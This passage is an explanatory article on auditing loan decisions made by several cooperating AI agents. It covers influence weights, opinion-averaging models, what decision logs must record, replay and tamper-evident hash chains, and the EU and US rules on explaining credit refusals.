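# Logging the factors in AI decisions and measuring the influence of each agent

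## What a decision audit records, and when influence has an exact weight

A decision audit examines how an organisation reached a particular decision: who or what took part, what information they used, and how much each of these affected the result. Auditors have long done this for decisions made by people or by fixed formulas. The work is harder when an organisation hands parts of a decision to large language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language), and harder still when several models work on the same case and pass results to one another.

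Banks already work this way. Westpac, an Australian bank, has five such programs in its lending processes, according to iTnews' *Westpac plugs five AWS AI agents into core lending processes*. Their jobs include classifying the transactions on bank statements, extracting data from payslips, and checking the payslip details against policy before a banker reviews the output. At the Singaporean bank DBS, specialised programs carry out more than 70 tasks to produce the first draft of a corporate credit memo, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. Deutsche Bank's technology chief says some smaller corporate loan decisions now take minutes instead of weeks, as reported in CNA's *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*. Faster decisions are not necessarily accurate, however. *MortarBench* (2026), a test built from mortgage underwriting tasks,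 found that general-purpose models without special adaptation had low accuracy.

The definitions below use an invented example in which a customer applies for a loan. Agent A scores the customer's credit history, agent B checks for signs of fraud, and agent C reads the documents. The bank then combines their results to approve or refuse the loan.

A, B and C are *agents*, meaning models, programs or people that take steps contributing to a decision. A loan officer who signs the final letter is also an agent. A *decision factor* is anything that could have affected the decision, such as the income field on the form, a payslip, the bank's minimum-income rule, or A's score if another agent reads it. A *run* is one complete execution, from the application to the answer. The *decision log* is the stored, time-ordered record of the events in that run, such as C opening the payslip, C sending an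 income figure to A, and A returning a score. An *attribution* is a statement of which factors, steps or agents produced the outcome, such as "The fraud check caused the rejection." An attribution may include a number, such as 30% for the fraud check, which is called an *influence weight*.

An auditor reviewing a refused loan may want to know what happened, what would have changed the outcome, or who should be held responsible. These questions are easy to confuse, and a record that is good for answering one can be useless for another.

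*Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes a basic level of logging that captures inputs, timestamps, tool use and final decisions. These records are enough to reconstruct what happened in a run. FINOS explicitly leaves the reasons why it happened to a higher, more expensive level of logging.

An auditor can't tell from a list of past events alone what would have changed the outcome. To work out whether the bank would have lent the money if C had read the payslip correctly, the auditor also needs to know the rule the bank used to combine the results, or have some way to run the case again. The same is true of most influence weights, since they usually compare the actual outcome with an alternative.

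Who should answer for a decision depends on duties and authority, which may have little to do with influence. James Alan Miller, writing for TechTarget, points out that a manager who makes the final call may be looking at a summary, score or shortlist prepared by software, but he still wants the record to name a person who owns the decision. A loan officer who signs whatever they are given changes no outcomes. But the bank may have hired that officer to catch mistakes, in which case a tiny influence weight is a reason to fault the officer and does not excuse them.

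### When the decision is a weighted sum

In one kind of system, influence weights are exact. Suppose each agent gives a mark from 0 to 100, higher being better for the applicant, and the bank computes

score = 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C

and lends at 60 or above. Our applicant gets 40 from A, 60 from B and 70 from C. The score is 20 + 18 + 14 = 52, so the bank refuses.

The contribution of an agent is its coefficient times the distance of its mark from a reference value. For A that is 0.5 × (40 − reference). The reference has to come from somewhere, and the table works through three candidates. (The averages are invented, like the rest of the case.)

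| Reference marks for A, B, C | A's contribution | B's contribution | C's contribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for all three | +20 | +18 | +14 | +52 |
| Average of all applicants: 70, 80, 70 | −15 | −6 | 0 | −21 |
| Average of applicants who barely pass: 46, 80, 65 | −3 | −6 | +1 | −8 |

Every row adds up to exactly the difference between this applicant's score and the score at the reference marks, because an extra point from A adds half a point to the score whatever B and C have found. An auditor could replace the reference marks with the real ones in any order and measure the same change for each agent. *Interprétabilité des modèles* (2020), a French survey of methods for insurers, gives the general formula for linear regression. Each variable's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, and the contributions sum to the prediction minus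 the average prediction.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) treats the coefficient alone as a global attribution, which describes the model as a whole, and the coefficient times the input as a local one, which describes a single prediction. A has the largest coefficient here for every applicant, but it may not have contributed the most to this applicant's rejection.

A feature's contribution to a linear prediction depends on the reference value it is compared with, which is easy to overlook. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) accepts that a feature adds exactly its coefficient times its value, but points out that this implicitly compares the value with zero. In the paper's example, a linear model uses a person's height, weight and gender. If the data code male as 0, a man's gender contributes zero; if they code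 male as 1, the same man's gender contributes −10, even though the models are equivalent. With the average as the reference, both codings give the same answer.

Lenders in the United States face this choice when they tell applicants why they refused credit. *Comment for 1002.9*, from the consumer-finance regulator CFPB, describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of applicants at or just above the pass mark. In the table, the main reason for refusal is credit history under the first method and the fraud check under the second. Both calculations are exact, but the reason in the applicant's letter would depend on which one the lender used.

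An exact weight therefore needs known coefficients, effects that add, and a stated reference. Even then, the table accounts only for the *score* of 52, a limit that matters more as cases get harder. The refusal is a yes-or-no result of applying the pass mark to that score, and either 16 more points from A or 27 more from B would have reversed it.

### When agents average one another's opinions

The bank's formula takes a single mark from each agent. Agents that exchange messages may revise their views several times, and then the weights have to account for which agents influenced which. The standard mathematical treatment is a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent holds a numerical opinion, and in every round it replaces that opinion with a weighted average of its own and the others', using fixed weights that sum to 1.

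For example, two agents might have opinions x₁ and x₂ about the probability that the customer will repay. Agent 1 gives itself and agent 2 a weight of 0.5 each, while agent 2 gives agent 1 a weight of 0.25 and itself 0.75.

new x₁ = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂
new x₂ = 0.25x₁ + 0.75x₂

If the two opinions start at 0.9 and 0.3, they move to 0.6 and 0.45 after one round, then to 0.525 and 0.4875, and approach 0.5. That limit is one third of the first starting opinion plus two thirds of the second, because each round of averaging leaves ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂ unchanged. Substituting the two update rules into this expression gives (1/6 + 1/6)x₁ + (1/6 + 1/2)x₂, which is ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₂ again. Once the two opinions are equal, this expression is just their shared value, so the starting opinions have influence weights of exactly 1/3 and 2/3.

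Neither number appears among the weights the agents used. Agent 1 gives its own opinion half the weight each round but ends up with a third of the influence on the consensus, because agent 2 gives its own opinion more weight. The same calculation works for larger groups. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) give sufficient conditions in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*: a path of influence connects every agent to every other, and at least one agent keeps some weight on its own view.

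Language models have so far behaved only partly like this. Yazici and colleagues ran groups of 20 agents for 80 rounds, with the weights written into their instructions. The agents converged at about the speed the theory predicts, but on a different consensus from the predicted one. The typical error of the predicted consensus was 0.32 on an opinion scale from 0 to 1. When sorted into for, neutral and against, the predictions matched the real result 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Discussions of bitcoin drifted towards "against" and discussions of veganism towards "for", even when initial opinions leaned heavily the other way.

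He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, got a much better fit for some models. Five copies of DeepSeek V3 discussed a fictional person called Noah for 20 rounds and followed DeGroot averaging almost perfectly, with a residual sum of 0.0087, while Mistral Large came out at 1.1025. These results conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues estimated the weights afterwards from the opinions they had observed, which is an easier test than predicting the end point from weights fixed in advance. They also chose Noah so that the models would have few prior views to fall back on. (Both teams used models that are well behind the current ones, so the particular figures may not carry over.)

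Prior views seem to be the main factor missing from the averaging formula. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that pulls every agent towards an opinion built into the model for that topic. This reduced the paper's measure of error in the group's mean opinion by up to 88%. Suppose a tenth of each update goes to the built-in opinion and the rest to DeGroot averaging. After 20 rounds the starting opinions together retain 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the weight, and in the long run they retain none. An auditor who divided the whole outcome among the agents' starting opinions would credit the agents with influence that mostly came from the training of the model they share.

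The network of messages is also a poor guide to influence. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what an agent could see from what influenced it. Their formula scores each source by multiplying its exposure by its standing in the network, and a setting for the width of attention determines how strongly influence is concentrated on the top-scoring source. If an agent sees two colleagues equally often and one has twice the standing of the other, their influence splits 67 to 33 at a width of 1, 91 to 9 at 0.3, and 56 to 44 at 3. The message log would be identical in all three cases. The experiments support the distinction, but the software also used the formula to select which messages each agent saw, so the results are weaker evidence about how agents distribute attention when nobody selects messages for them.

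### Three objections and one refusal

Suppose the bank replaces the score with a rule. Each agent either objects to the loan or doesn't, and the bank refuses if A objects and at least one of B and C objects. In this case all three object, so the bank refuses. How much did each agent contribute to the refusal?

The method that worked for the score fails here, even though the rule is completely known, there is no randomness, and nobody influenced anybody else. If A has objected and C hasn't, an objection from B turns an approval into a refusal. But if A and C have both objected, an objection from B changes nothing, so no single coefficient for B can be right in both situations.

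A weighted sum with a cutoff can reproduce the rule in every possible case, but the rule doesn't determine the weights. The objections from A, B and C could count 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 points, with refusal at 0.7 or more. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 with a cutoff of 0.9 give the same decisions, as do weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 with a cutoff of 0.7. A's weight could therefore be 40% or 80%, and loan applications can't be used to tell which. The first set even gives B more weight than C, although the two are interchangeable in the rule.

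Some people would not give numbers at all. They would record in the file only that A, B and C objected and what each found. US credit rules come close to this. The lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, but the CFPB's commentary does not require it to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

Others treat the refusal as a total to divide into shares. The best-known method, the Shapley value, averages an agent's added effect over all the orders in which the agents could have joined. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) states that, for a model's prediction, the shares add up to the difference between that prediction and its expected value.

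A more experimental approach is to rerun the decision with one part changed and see whether the outcome changes. The bank lends if A's objection is removed, but still refuses if only B's or only C's is. The simplest version of this test, the leave-one-out effect, therefore assigns B and C zero influence, even though A could not have blocked the loan alone.

The remaining approach examines only the run that took place, looking for signs of influence such as a figure that one agent copied from another or the moment the outcome became fixed. If A objected first, then B, then C, B's objection made the refusal certain before C's arrived. If C had finished reading the documents a minute before B finished the fraud check, the same kind of evidence would point to C instead.

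## What a log must contain for a decision to be reconstructed

An auditor starts from the decision log, whichever way they try to explain the refusal. Suppose the bank is using the weighted score again, and the applicant who got 52 complains that the bank misread their payslip, which shows a monthly income of €3,200. An auditor could investigate the complaint with the log below, which is invented and shortened. The last column lists each event's *parents*, the earlier events whose output was available to it.

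| Event | Time | Who | What happened | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:00 | Intake software | Receives the application | none |
| 2 | 09:00:02 | C | Opens the payslip | 1 |
| 3 | 09:00:03 | B | Fraud database returns an address mismatch | 1 |
| 4 | 09:00:05 | C | Sends A an income figure of €2,300 | 2 |
| 5 | 09:00:06 | A | Reads C's message | 4 |
| 6 | 09:00:09 | A | Returns a mark of 40 | 1, 5 |
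| 7 | 09:00:10 | B | Sends A a note about the address | 3 |
| 8 | 09:00:11 | B | Returns a mark of 60 | 3 |
| 9 | 09:00:12 | C | Returns a mark of 70 | 2 |
| 10 | 09:00:13 | Scoring rule | Computes 52 and refuses | 6, 8, 9 |
| 11 | 09:14:40 | Loan officer | Confirms the refusal | 10 |

To rebuild the dependency graph, the auditor draws an arrow from each parent to every event that lists it:

1 → 2, 3, 6
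2 → 4, 9
3 → 7, 8
4 → 5
5 → 6
6, 8, 9 → 10
10 → 11

The arrows lead back from event 11 to every earlier event except event 7. B sent its note before the bank refused the loan, but A had already returned its mark and never read the note. In a plain list sorted by time, the note would look like part of the reason for the refusal.

The arrows lead from the payslip to the refusal by two routes, one through C's mark and one through the message to A. C's mark counts for a fifth of the score, so raising it from 70 to 100 would add only 6 points, and the bank would still refuse the loan at 58. An auditor who knew only about that route would conclude that no misreading of the payslip could have changed the outcome. But C also gave A the wrong income. If the correct figure would have raised A's mark from 40 to 56, the misreading caused the refusal.

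The log can't show whether that "if" holds. It shows that A had the income figure, but A may have based its mark entirely on missed repayments, in which case it would have given 40 at any income. The log would contain the same events and arrows whether or not income affected the mark. Liu and colleagues distinguish between what an agent could see and what influenced it.

The arrows also become less useful as agents read more. A language model can draw on anything in the text it receives, so a cautious designer would log every item in that text as a parent of the output. If an agent receives 40 earlier messages, its output has 40 parents, and after a few steps almost every item descends from almost every earlier one. A system could ask the agent to name the items it relied on, which would give a graph with fewer arrows, but those arrows would depend on the agent's own account.

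### What each field is for

The run identifier shows which application each log entry belongs to. A bank handles many applications at once, and without this identifier an auditor couldn't tell which of two payslips opened in the same second led to a given refusal. The agent identifier has to name the agent as well as the model, because agents A and C may be the same model with different instructions. Without the agent identifier, nobody can tell which of them produced the wrong income figure.

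Parent links are easy to leave out. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard for AI logs, lists a timestamp, a source, an event code, the content and a severity level as possible components of an entry. It doesn't list a parent, although a separate clause requires logging to make events traceable to one another where this is feasible and needed for risk management. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does, gives each operation an identifier and at most one parent, normally the operation that called it. Event 10 depends on three marks, so the bank would have to add OpenTelemetry's "links" to record all of them.

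Recorded times can be wrong. A's mark and B's note are a second apart, so if the clocks on two machines disagreed by two seconds, the log could show them in the wrong order. ISO/IEC asks developers to explain and justify how accurate their timestamps are. Here the parent links resolve the doubt, since event 6 doesn't list event 7 as a parent. The log still needs times, because without them an auditor couldn't work out which lending policy was in force or how long the loan officer had the case.

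The log must also record which versions of the model, its settings, its instructions (the prompt) and the scoring rule were used. A provider can update a model without changing its name, and a bank can quickly edit a prompt. Without version records, an auditor can't tell whether two similar applicants got different answers because their circumstances differed or because the system changed between the two decisions. OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that responded, which can differ when the requested name is an alias.

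A model's *context* is all the text it receives for one call, including its instructions, earlier messages and any documents. The bank has to save this text as the model received it. Software often shortens or summarises older messages to make them fit, so an auditor can't reliably recover the context by joining the logged messages. If C's original message described the €2,300 as "possibly misread" and a summary dropped those words, only the saved context would show that A never received the warning.

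The log should also keep a copy of each document as the agent received it. FINOS asks for data sources, timestamps and indicators of data quality, but a pointer to a source is of little use once the source has changed. The applicant might upload a clearer scan of the payslip the next day. An auditor who followed the pointer would then find a legible €3,200 and couldn't tell how C got €2,300. If an agent finds documents by searching, the log should also keep the query and the list of results. Otherwise the auditor can't distinguish a document the agent ignored from one it never received.

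For tool calls, the log needs the exact request, the full result and any failures. Suppose the fraud database had timed out and B's software had filled in a default mark of 60. The score would still be 52, and a log that kept only the mark would make a missing check look like a finding. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), the German electrical engineering association's summary of the logging drafts, includes failed operations, retries and fallbacks among the information ISO/IEC's draft calls for. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard, goes a little further by defining an event to include an expected change that does not occur, so a reply that never came would count as an event.

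Messages need one entry for sending and another for reading. Event 7 has only a sending entry, so the auditor knows that B's note played no part in A's mark. If the bank didn't log reading, the note would appear to have reached A. The sending entry is needed too, because without it nobody could find out that B had tried to pass on the mismatch.

The options an agent considered are the hardest information to record. FINOS asks organisations to log, where possible, which alternatives an agent rejected and why, including why it chose one tool over another. Without this, an auditor can't tell whether C considered asking for a clearer scan. Ordinary software doesn't produce this information, so the agent has to write it out, and FINOS wants it to do so before each tool call. An explanation written beforehand can't have been made up to fit the tool's result, though it may still be wrong about what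 drove the choice. FINOS also warns that some providers hide part of their models' reasoning, and that organisations using those models can't reach its highest tier of logging however much they spend.

The log should record every rule check, whether it passes or fails. If the bank records only failures, a missing entry for the minimum-income rule could mean either that the applicant met the minimum or that the software never applied the rule. Each entry should also include the values the rule used, because incomes of €2,300 and €3,200 might fall on different sides of the minimum.

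The loan officer's confirmation (event 11) came 14 minutes after the refusal, but the log doesn't show whether the officer studied the case for 14 minutes or opened it ten seconds before confirming. It also doesn't show what was on the screen. The officer could have noticed the misread payslip if it was displayed next to the figure, but not if the screen showed only "52, refuse". To find out whether its officers catch mistakes, a bank needs to record when they open a case, what the software displays and any outcome they change.

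### Narrating, replaying and testing alternatives

How much of this a bank should keep depends on what it wants to do with the log later.

| The log is enough to | It holds | What it can establish about the payslip |
|---|---|---|
| Narrate | Events, times, agents, parent links and outcomes | C gave A an income of €2,300 |
| Replay | Also the exact contexts, model outputs, tool results and order of arrival | Those outputs lead to a score of 52 and a refusal |
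| Test alternatives | Also working copies of the models, tools and data as they were | What mark A gives when the income is €3,200 |

Because the scoring rule is known, a narrative log is enough to test what would have happened if C had given a different mark. But no known formula produces A's mark, so the auditor has to run A again.

Programmers have long used *record-and-replay* to track down faults that are hard to reproduce. Most of a program behaves the same way whenever it receives the same inputs, so programmers need to record only what comes in from outside. When the program runs again, the replay software supplies the recorded inputs instead of fetching new ones.

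For the loan system, the outside inputs include the application, the payslip and the reply from the fraud database. The language models' outputs also count, because the bank's own code can't compute them. So do the officer's decision, anything an agent reads from memory, the clock time and any random numbers the code uses. When agents work in parallel, the recording must also preserve the order in which their messages arrived. If B had been three seconds faster, A could have read the note about the address before giving its mark.

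In a replay, the bank's code starts from the recorded application and requests C's reading of the payslip. It receives "€2,300" from the recording, builds the context for A, receives a mark of 40, and continues until it reaches 52 and refuses the application. The replay software can compare every request with the original. If the code builds a context for A that differs from the saved one, something the log didn't capture affected the first run. A replay therefore also tests whether the log is complete, at least for everything that passes through the bank's code.

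But this kind of replay never calls the models, so it can show that a mark of 40 led to a refusal but not why A gave 40.

To test an alternative, the auditor replays the recording up to the point of interest, changes one thing, and lets the system run live from there. If the auditor changes the income in event 4 to €3,200, the graph shows which events to run again. A has to read the new message and give a new mark, the rule has to compute a new score, and somebody has to show the result to an officer. B's events don't descend from event 4, so its recorded mark of 60 can stay. If the auditor wants to correct C's reading of the payslip, and not only its message to A, C's own mark also has to be run again.

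This requires much more than a good log. The provider may have withdrawn the version of the model that A used. The fraud database will have changed since that morning, so the bank needs a copy from that time, or at least a stand-in that gives the same answers. Any tool that acts on the world needs a harmless substitute, or the test might send the applicant a second refusal letter. A may also give different marks for identical input, so a single rerun is weak evidence.

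FINOS's four tiers of logging follow a different order. Tier 1 already requires enough data and prompts to reproduce a problem in a laboratory. Tier 2 adds written reasoning and confidence scores, and Tier 3 adds fuller context and protection against tampering. Moving up the tiers mostly gives a bank a better account of a decision. No tier requires the bank to keep an old model or database available, so a bank could reach Tier 3 and still be unable to find out what A would have done with €3,200.

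### Shared memory and side channels

Agents don't always send each other messages. C might write the income into a customer profile that A reads a few seconds later. To connect the two events, the log has to record each write, each read, and which version of the profile the reader got. Recording only that A read the profile is not enough, because another agent may have changed the figure before or after.

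Memory can also outlast a run. Suppose A noted in March that payslips from a certain employer are often forged, and that note lowered a different customer's mark in October. The parent of the October mark is an event in another customer's run, so an auditor who collects only the events with the October run identifier won't find it. FINOS asks for records that connect related decisions across sessions, which would help. But if the bank deletes its logs after six months, the March entry will be gone by October, while the note is still in use.

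Agents may also influence each other in ways that leave no trace in the log. A fraud service might count all recent lookups of a person and treat a high count as suspicious. If A looks up the applicant first, its query raises the count that B receives. A has then affected B's mark without writing anything for B to read. File names, shared caches and agents' response times can carry information in similar ways.

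The graph may therefore include an arrow for information that was never used, or lack one where there was a real influence. Missing arrows are worse for an auditor because they undermine the claim that event 7 had no effect. ISO/IEC's draft partly addresses this by listing handoffs between AI systems and coordination between several models among the things to log. A bank can reduce the remaining omissions by letting agents reach files, memory and tools only through software that records every access. This software has to be separate from the agents, since an agent that writes its own log can leave things out.

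### Volume, privacy and later alterations

Complete logs get large because each new call to a model usually repeats most of the previous context. Suppose a run has 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word, about four characters on average). Saving the whole context every time means storing 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million tokens, which is roughly 10 megabytes of text. The bank can avoid this repetition without losing anything by saving each piece of text once and giving each call an ordered list of the pieces it used. The text of the run then takes up only 100,000 tokens, or 0.4 megabytes. At 10,000 applications a day, this reduces the text stored daily from about 100 gigabytes to 4.

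Storage is only part of the expense. FINOS points out that asking a model to write out its reasoning adds to the tokens the organisation pays for, and that heavy logging can slow the agents down. A more basic problem, noted in ISO/IEC's draft, is that developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This favours saving raw contexts over saving a list of fields chosen in advance, but raw contexts are the most expensive and most sensitive option.

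These logs are sensitive because they hold the payslip, the credit history and the suspicion of fraud together. At FINOS's lowest tier, for low-stakes uses with human oversight, an organisation keeps almost nothing about individual decisions, on the grounds that a leak could do more harm than the audit would do good. It must record why it chose this tier. ISO/IEC's draft mentions removing identifying details as another way to protect people, but this can weaken the log as evidence. If A gave a low mark because of the applicant's employer, nobody can reproduce that mark from a context that omits the employer's name. The bank could keep the full text encrypted and give most staff a redacted copy.

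Someone may also change the records afterwards. After the complaint, an employee could edit event 4 to read €3,200, which would make it look as if C had done its job. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. The bank stores a code with every event, computed from the event and the code before it:

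code₁ = hash(event 1)
codeₙ = hash(event n, codeₙ₋₁)

If an employee changes event 4, it no longer matches its code. Replacing that code means event 5 no longer matches its own, and so on up to event 11. The employee could recompute all eight codes from event 4 onwards and produce a chain that looks perfect. To make this detectable, the bank has to give the latest code to somebody it doesn't control, who can then show that the final code used to be different. Events are protected only once the bank has sent a code covering them, so if it sends one each midnight, anyone with access can rewrite the day's events until then.

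FINOS distinguishes records that are hard to alter from records whose alteration an outsider can detect. It argues that logs that only the operator can vouch for satisfy the form of the EU's record-keeping rule but weaken its purpose. The VeritasChain Standards Organization has proposed a framework that combines hash chains and digital signatures with a public log that allows only additions. This description comes from a press release by the framework's promoter. The framework also uses Merkle trees, which combine hashes in pairs until one remains. Checking that an event belongs to a set of a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. An applicant's lawyer could therefore verify one entry without seeing any other customer's data.

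Customers have a right to have their data deleted, but any change to the log breaks the chain. The proposed solution is crypto-shredding, in which the bank encrypts each customer's data with a separate key and computes the chain from the encrypted text. To delete the data, the bank destroys the key. The codes still match because the encrypted text hasn't changed, but nobody can read the data. These methods don't help if an entry was false or missing when the bank first wrote the log.

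### What the law and the standards require

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. Annex III includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. A and C would probably be covered as parts of a lending system, but B might not be if a company sold it separately.

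Article 12 is short and mostly describes purposes. Logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the product goes on sale, and let the organisation using the system monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result, only for remote biometric identification, so a lender has no such list to follow. FINOS, an industry group, interprets the article to mean that its Tier 3 satisfies the basic requirement and that Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems. The article itself does not require logs to record reasoning.

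Article 19 of the Act requires providers, who develop a system, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, who use the system. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial-services law already requires. Six months is a short time for someone who discovers a mistake in a decision only when they next apply for a loan. CEN's draft would extend the period where a harm is irreversible, requiring logs to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed.

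Two unfinished standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 covers the technical side of logging, and CEN's draft, prEN 18229-1, connects that work to the Act. Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that a company following the European standard can be presumed to comply with the law. In June 2026 he reported that the international standard had just become a final draft and that the European one had reached public enquiry. The German standards institute, DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page *Artificial intelligence* (2026) but still labels the German version a final draft, so the year in the title doesn't prove that the standard has been published. CEN plans to publish its standard on 30 May 2027.

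Both drafts are mainly about whether a system works properly. CEN defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The loan system could pass that test even on the day C misread the payslip. Much of the information that VDE lists from ISO/IEC's draft concerns errors and how the system handled them, but the misreading produced no error message.

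OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI agents, which have no legal force, standardise the names of fields for agents, models, tool calls and token counts. In 2025 the project still classed them as under development. Recording the text of prompts and replies is optional, partly because it can be long and contain personal data. A bank that accepts the defaults can use its log to describe the steps in a decision but can't replay them, because the log lacks that text.

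None of these rules or standards requires influence weights, as far as their published contents show. Article 12 requires events to be logged, and OpenTelemetry has no standard field for a weight. Neither the event categories in CEN's draft nor VDE's summary of ISO/IEC's draft includes one. FINOS comes closest, asking organisations to record decision factors, confidence levels and how one agent's decisions influence another's. It doesn't specify how to measure that influence, and a confidence score doesn't measure it. A could be 90% confident in its mark of 40 without anyone knowing how much of the mark came from the income figure. To find out, the auditor would have to rerun A with the correct income, but the retention rules for logs don't require the bank to keep the version of A that made the original decision.

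## The case for recording reasons instead of weights

Some lawyers and researchers think the log doesn't need weights. In the payslip case, the applicant needs to know that the bank took their monthly income to be €2,300, and the log already records that. They can respond by sending the payslip again. If the bank had told them that the credit check accounted for 40% of the refusal, they wouldn't know what to send, because no document could prove that the right figure was 25%.

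An investigator can also judge, without percentages, whether the bank treated the applicant properly. They need to find out which rule the bank applied, whether its information was correct, and whether the loan officer had a real chance to disagree. These answers don't depend on a choice of reference value, whereas even the exact weights in the bank's scoring formula do.

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops this into a general proposal. It starts from English administrative law, which courts use to review public bodies' decisions. Courts ask whether the official reached the decision properly, and usually not whether the outcome was right. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but officials must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and they must not rely on incorrect facts. They may take advice, but they can't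 hand the whole decision to somebody else.

Cobbe and colleagues don't want to impose these standards on private companies, but they do want companies to keep records that would let an outsider check the whole process against whatever standards apply, a property they call *reviewability*. The records start well before the first application arrives. The bank's would cover why it automated lending, how it tested the agents, and who set the pass mark at 60. Influence weights for A, B and C wouldn't show whether somebody picked 60 without testing it.

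Cobbe and colleagues also warn that indiscriminate recording can make useful information hard to find and put people's privacy at risk, so they favour records chosen for the people who will read them. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to save raw contexts because nobody knows in advance what will matter. A bank could keep the full log under restricted access and prepare shorter accounts from it, but somebody would still have to choose what goes into them.

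In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) focus on proving that an organisation followed its own rules. A process has *procedural regularity* if the organisation announces its rules and applies them consistently. They argue that publishing the source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to prove this. Most people can't read the code, and in machine learning the rule comes from the data, so the code reveals little about it. Even a reader who understood the published rule could wonder whether the organisation had used it in their case.

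### What European law asks for

An Austrian case shows that people can learn very little from a statement of weights. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that this information didn't explain how the company had arrived at the score.

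The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. A second Austrian court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether this included the influence of each input on CK's rating. The Austrian court's expert thought she should receive the formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so that she could check the company's account.

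The CJEU ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and clear enough for her to contest the decision. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, so a bank couldn't meet this duty by sending an applicant its decision log. The ruling doesn't require a figure for each input's influence. The court suggested that a company might explain a credit profile by telling the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

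The CJEU also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exempt all trade secrets from disclosure in advance. Cobbe and colleagues similarly argue that it is unfair to expect ordinary people to understand and challenge the models used to make decisions about them.

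The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might argue that it doesn't apply to a refusal confirmed by a loan officer. The strength of that argument would depend on how much the officer really decides. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness, if the decision seriously affects someone. That person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer group BEUC, argues that these explanations must be good enough for people to challenge the decision.

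According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which follows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, other laws can restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR therefore comes first where both would apply.

The date from which a refused applicant can use Article 86 is less clear. This year's amendments postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't directly cover it. But section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

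### Choosing the principal reasons in the United States

US law requires less explanation but is stricter about its form. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender can't just say the applicant failed to reach the required score. The CFPB's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

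These duties still apply after recent changes. On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular about giving reasons for decisions made with complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists a second withdrawn circular, which told lenders not to rely on the CFPB's sample list of reasons when the checklist omitted the real ones. Both circulars were guidance, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons. Regulation B changed on 21 July 2026, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination claims, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programmes.

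The commentary's two methods for choosing reasons from a credit score can rank the same factors differently. In this invented example, an applicant needs 150 points and gets 130.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Shortfall | Average of applicants who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 72 | 22 | 56 | 6 |
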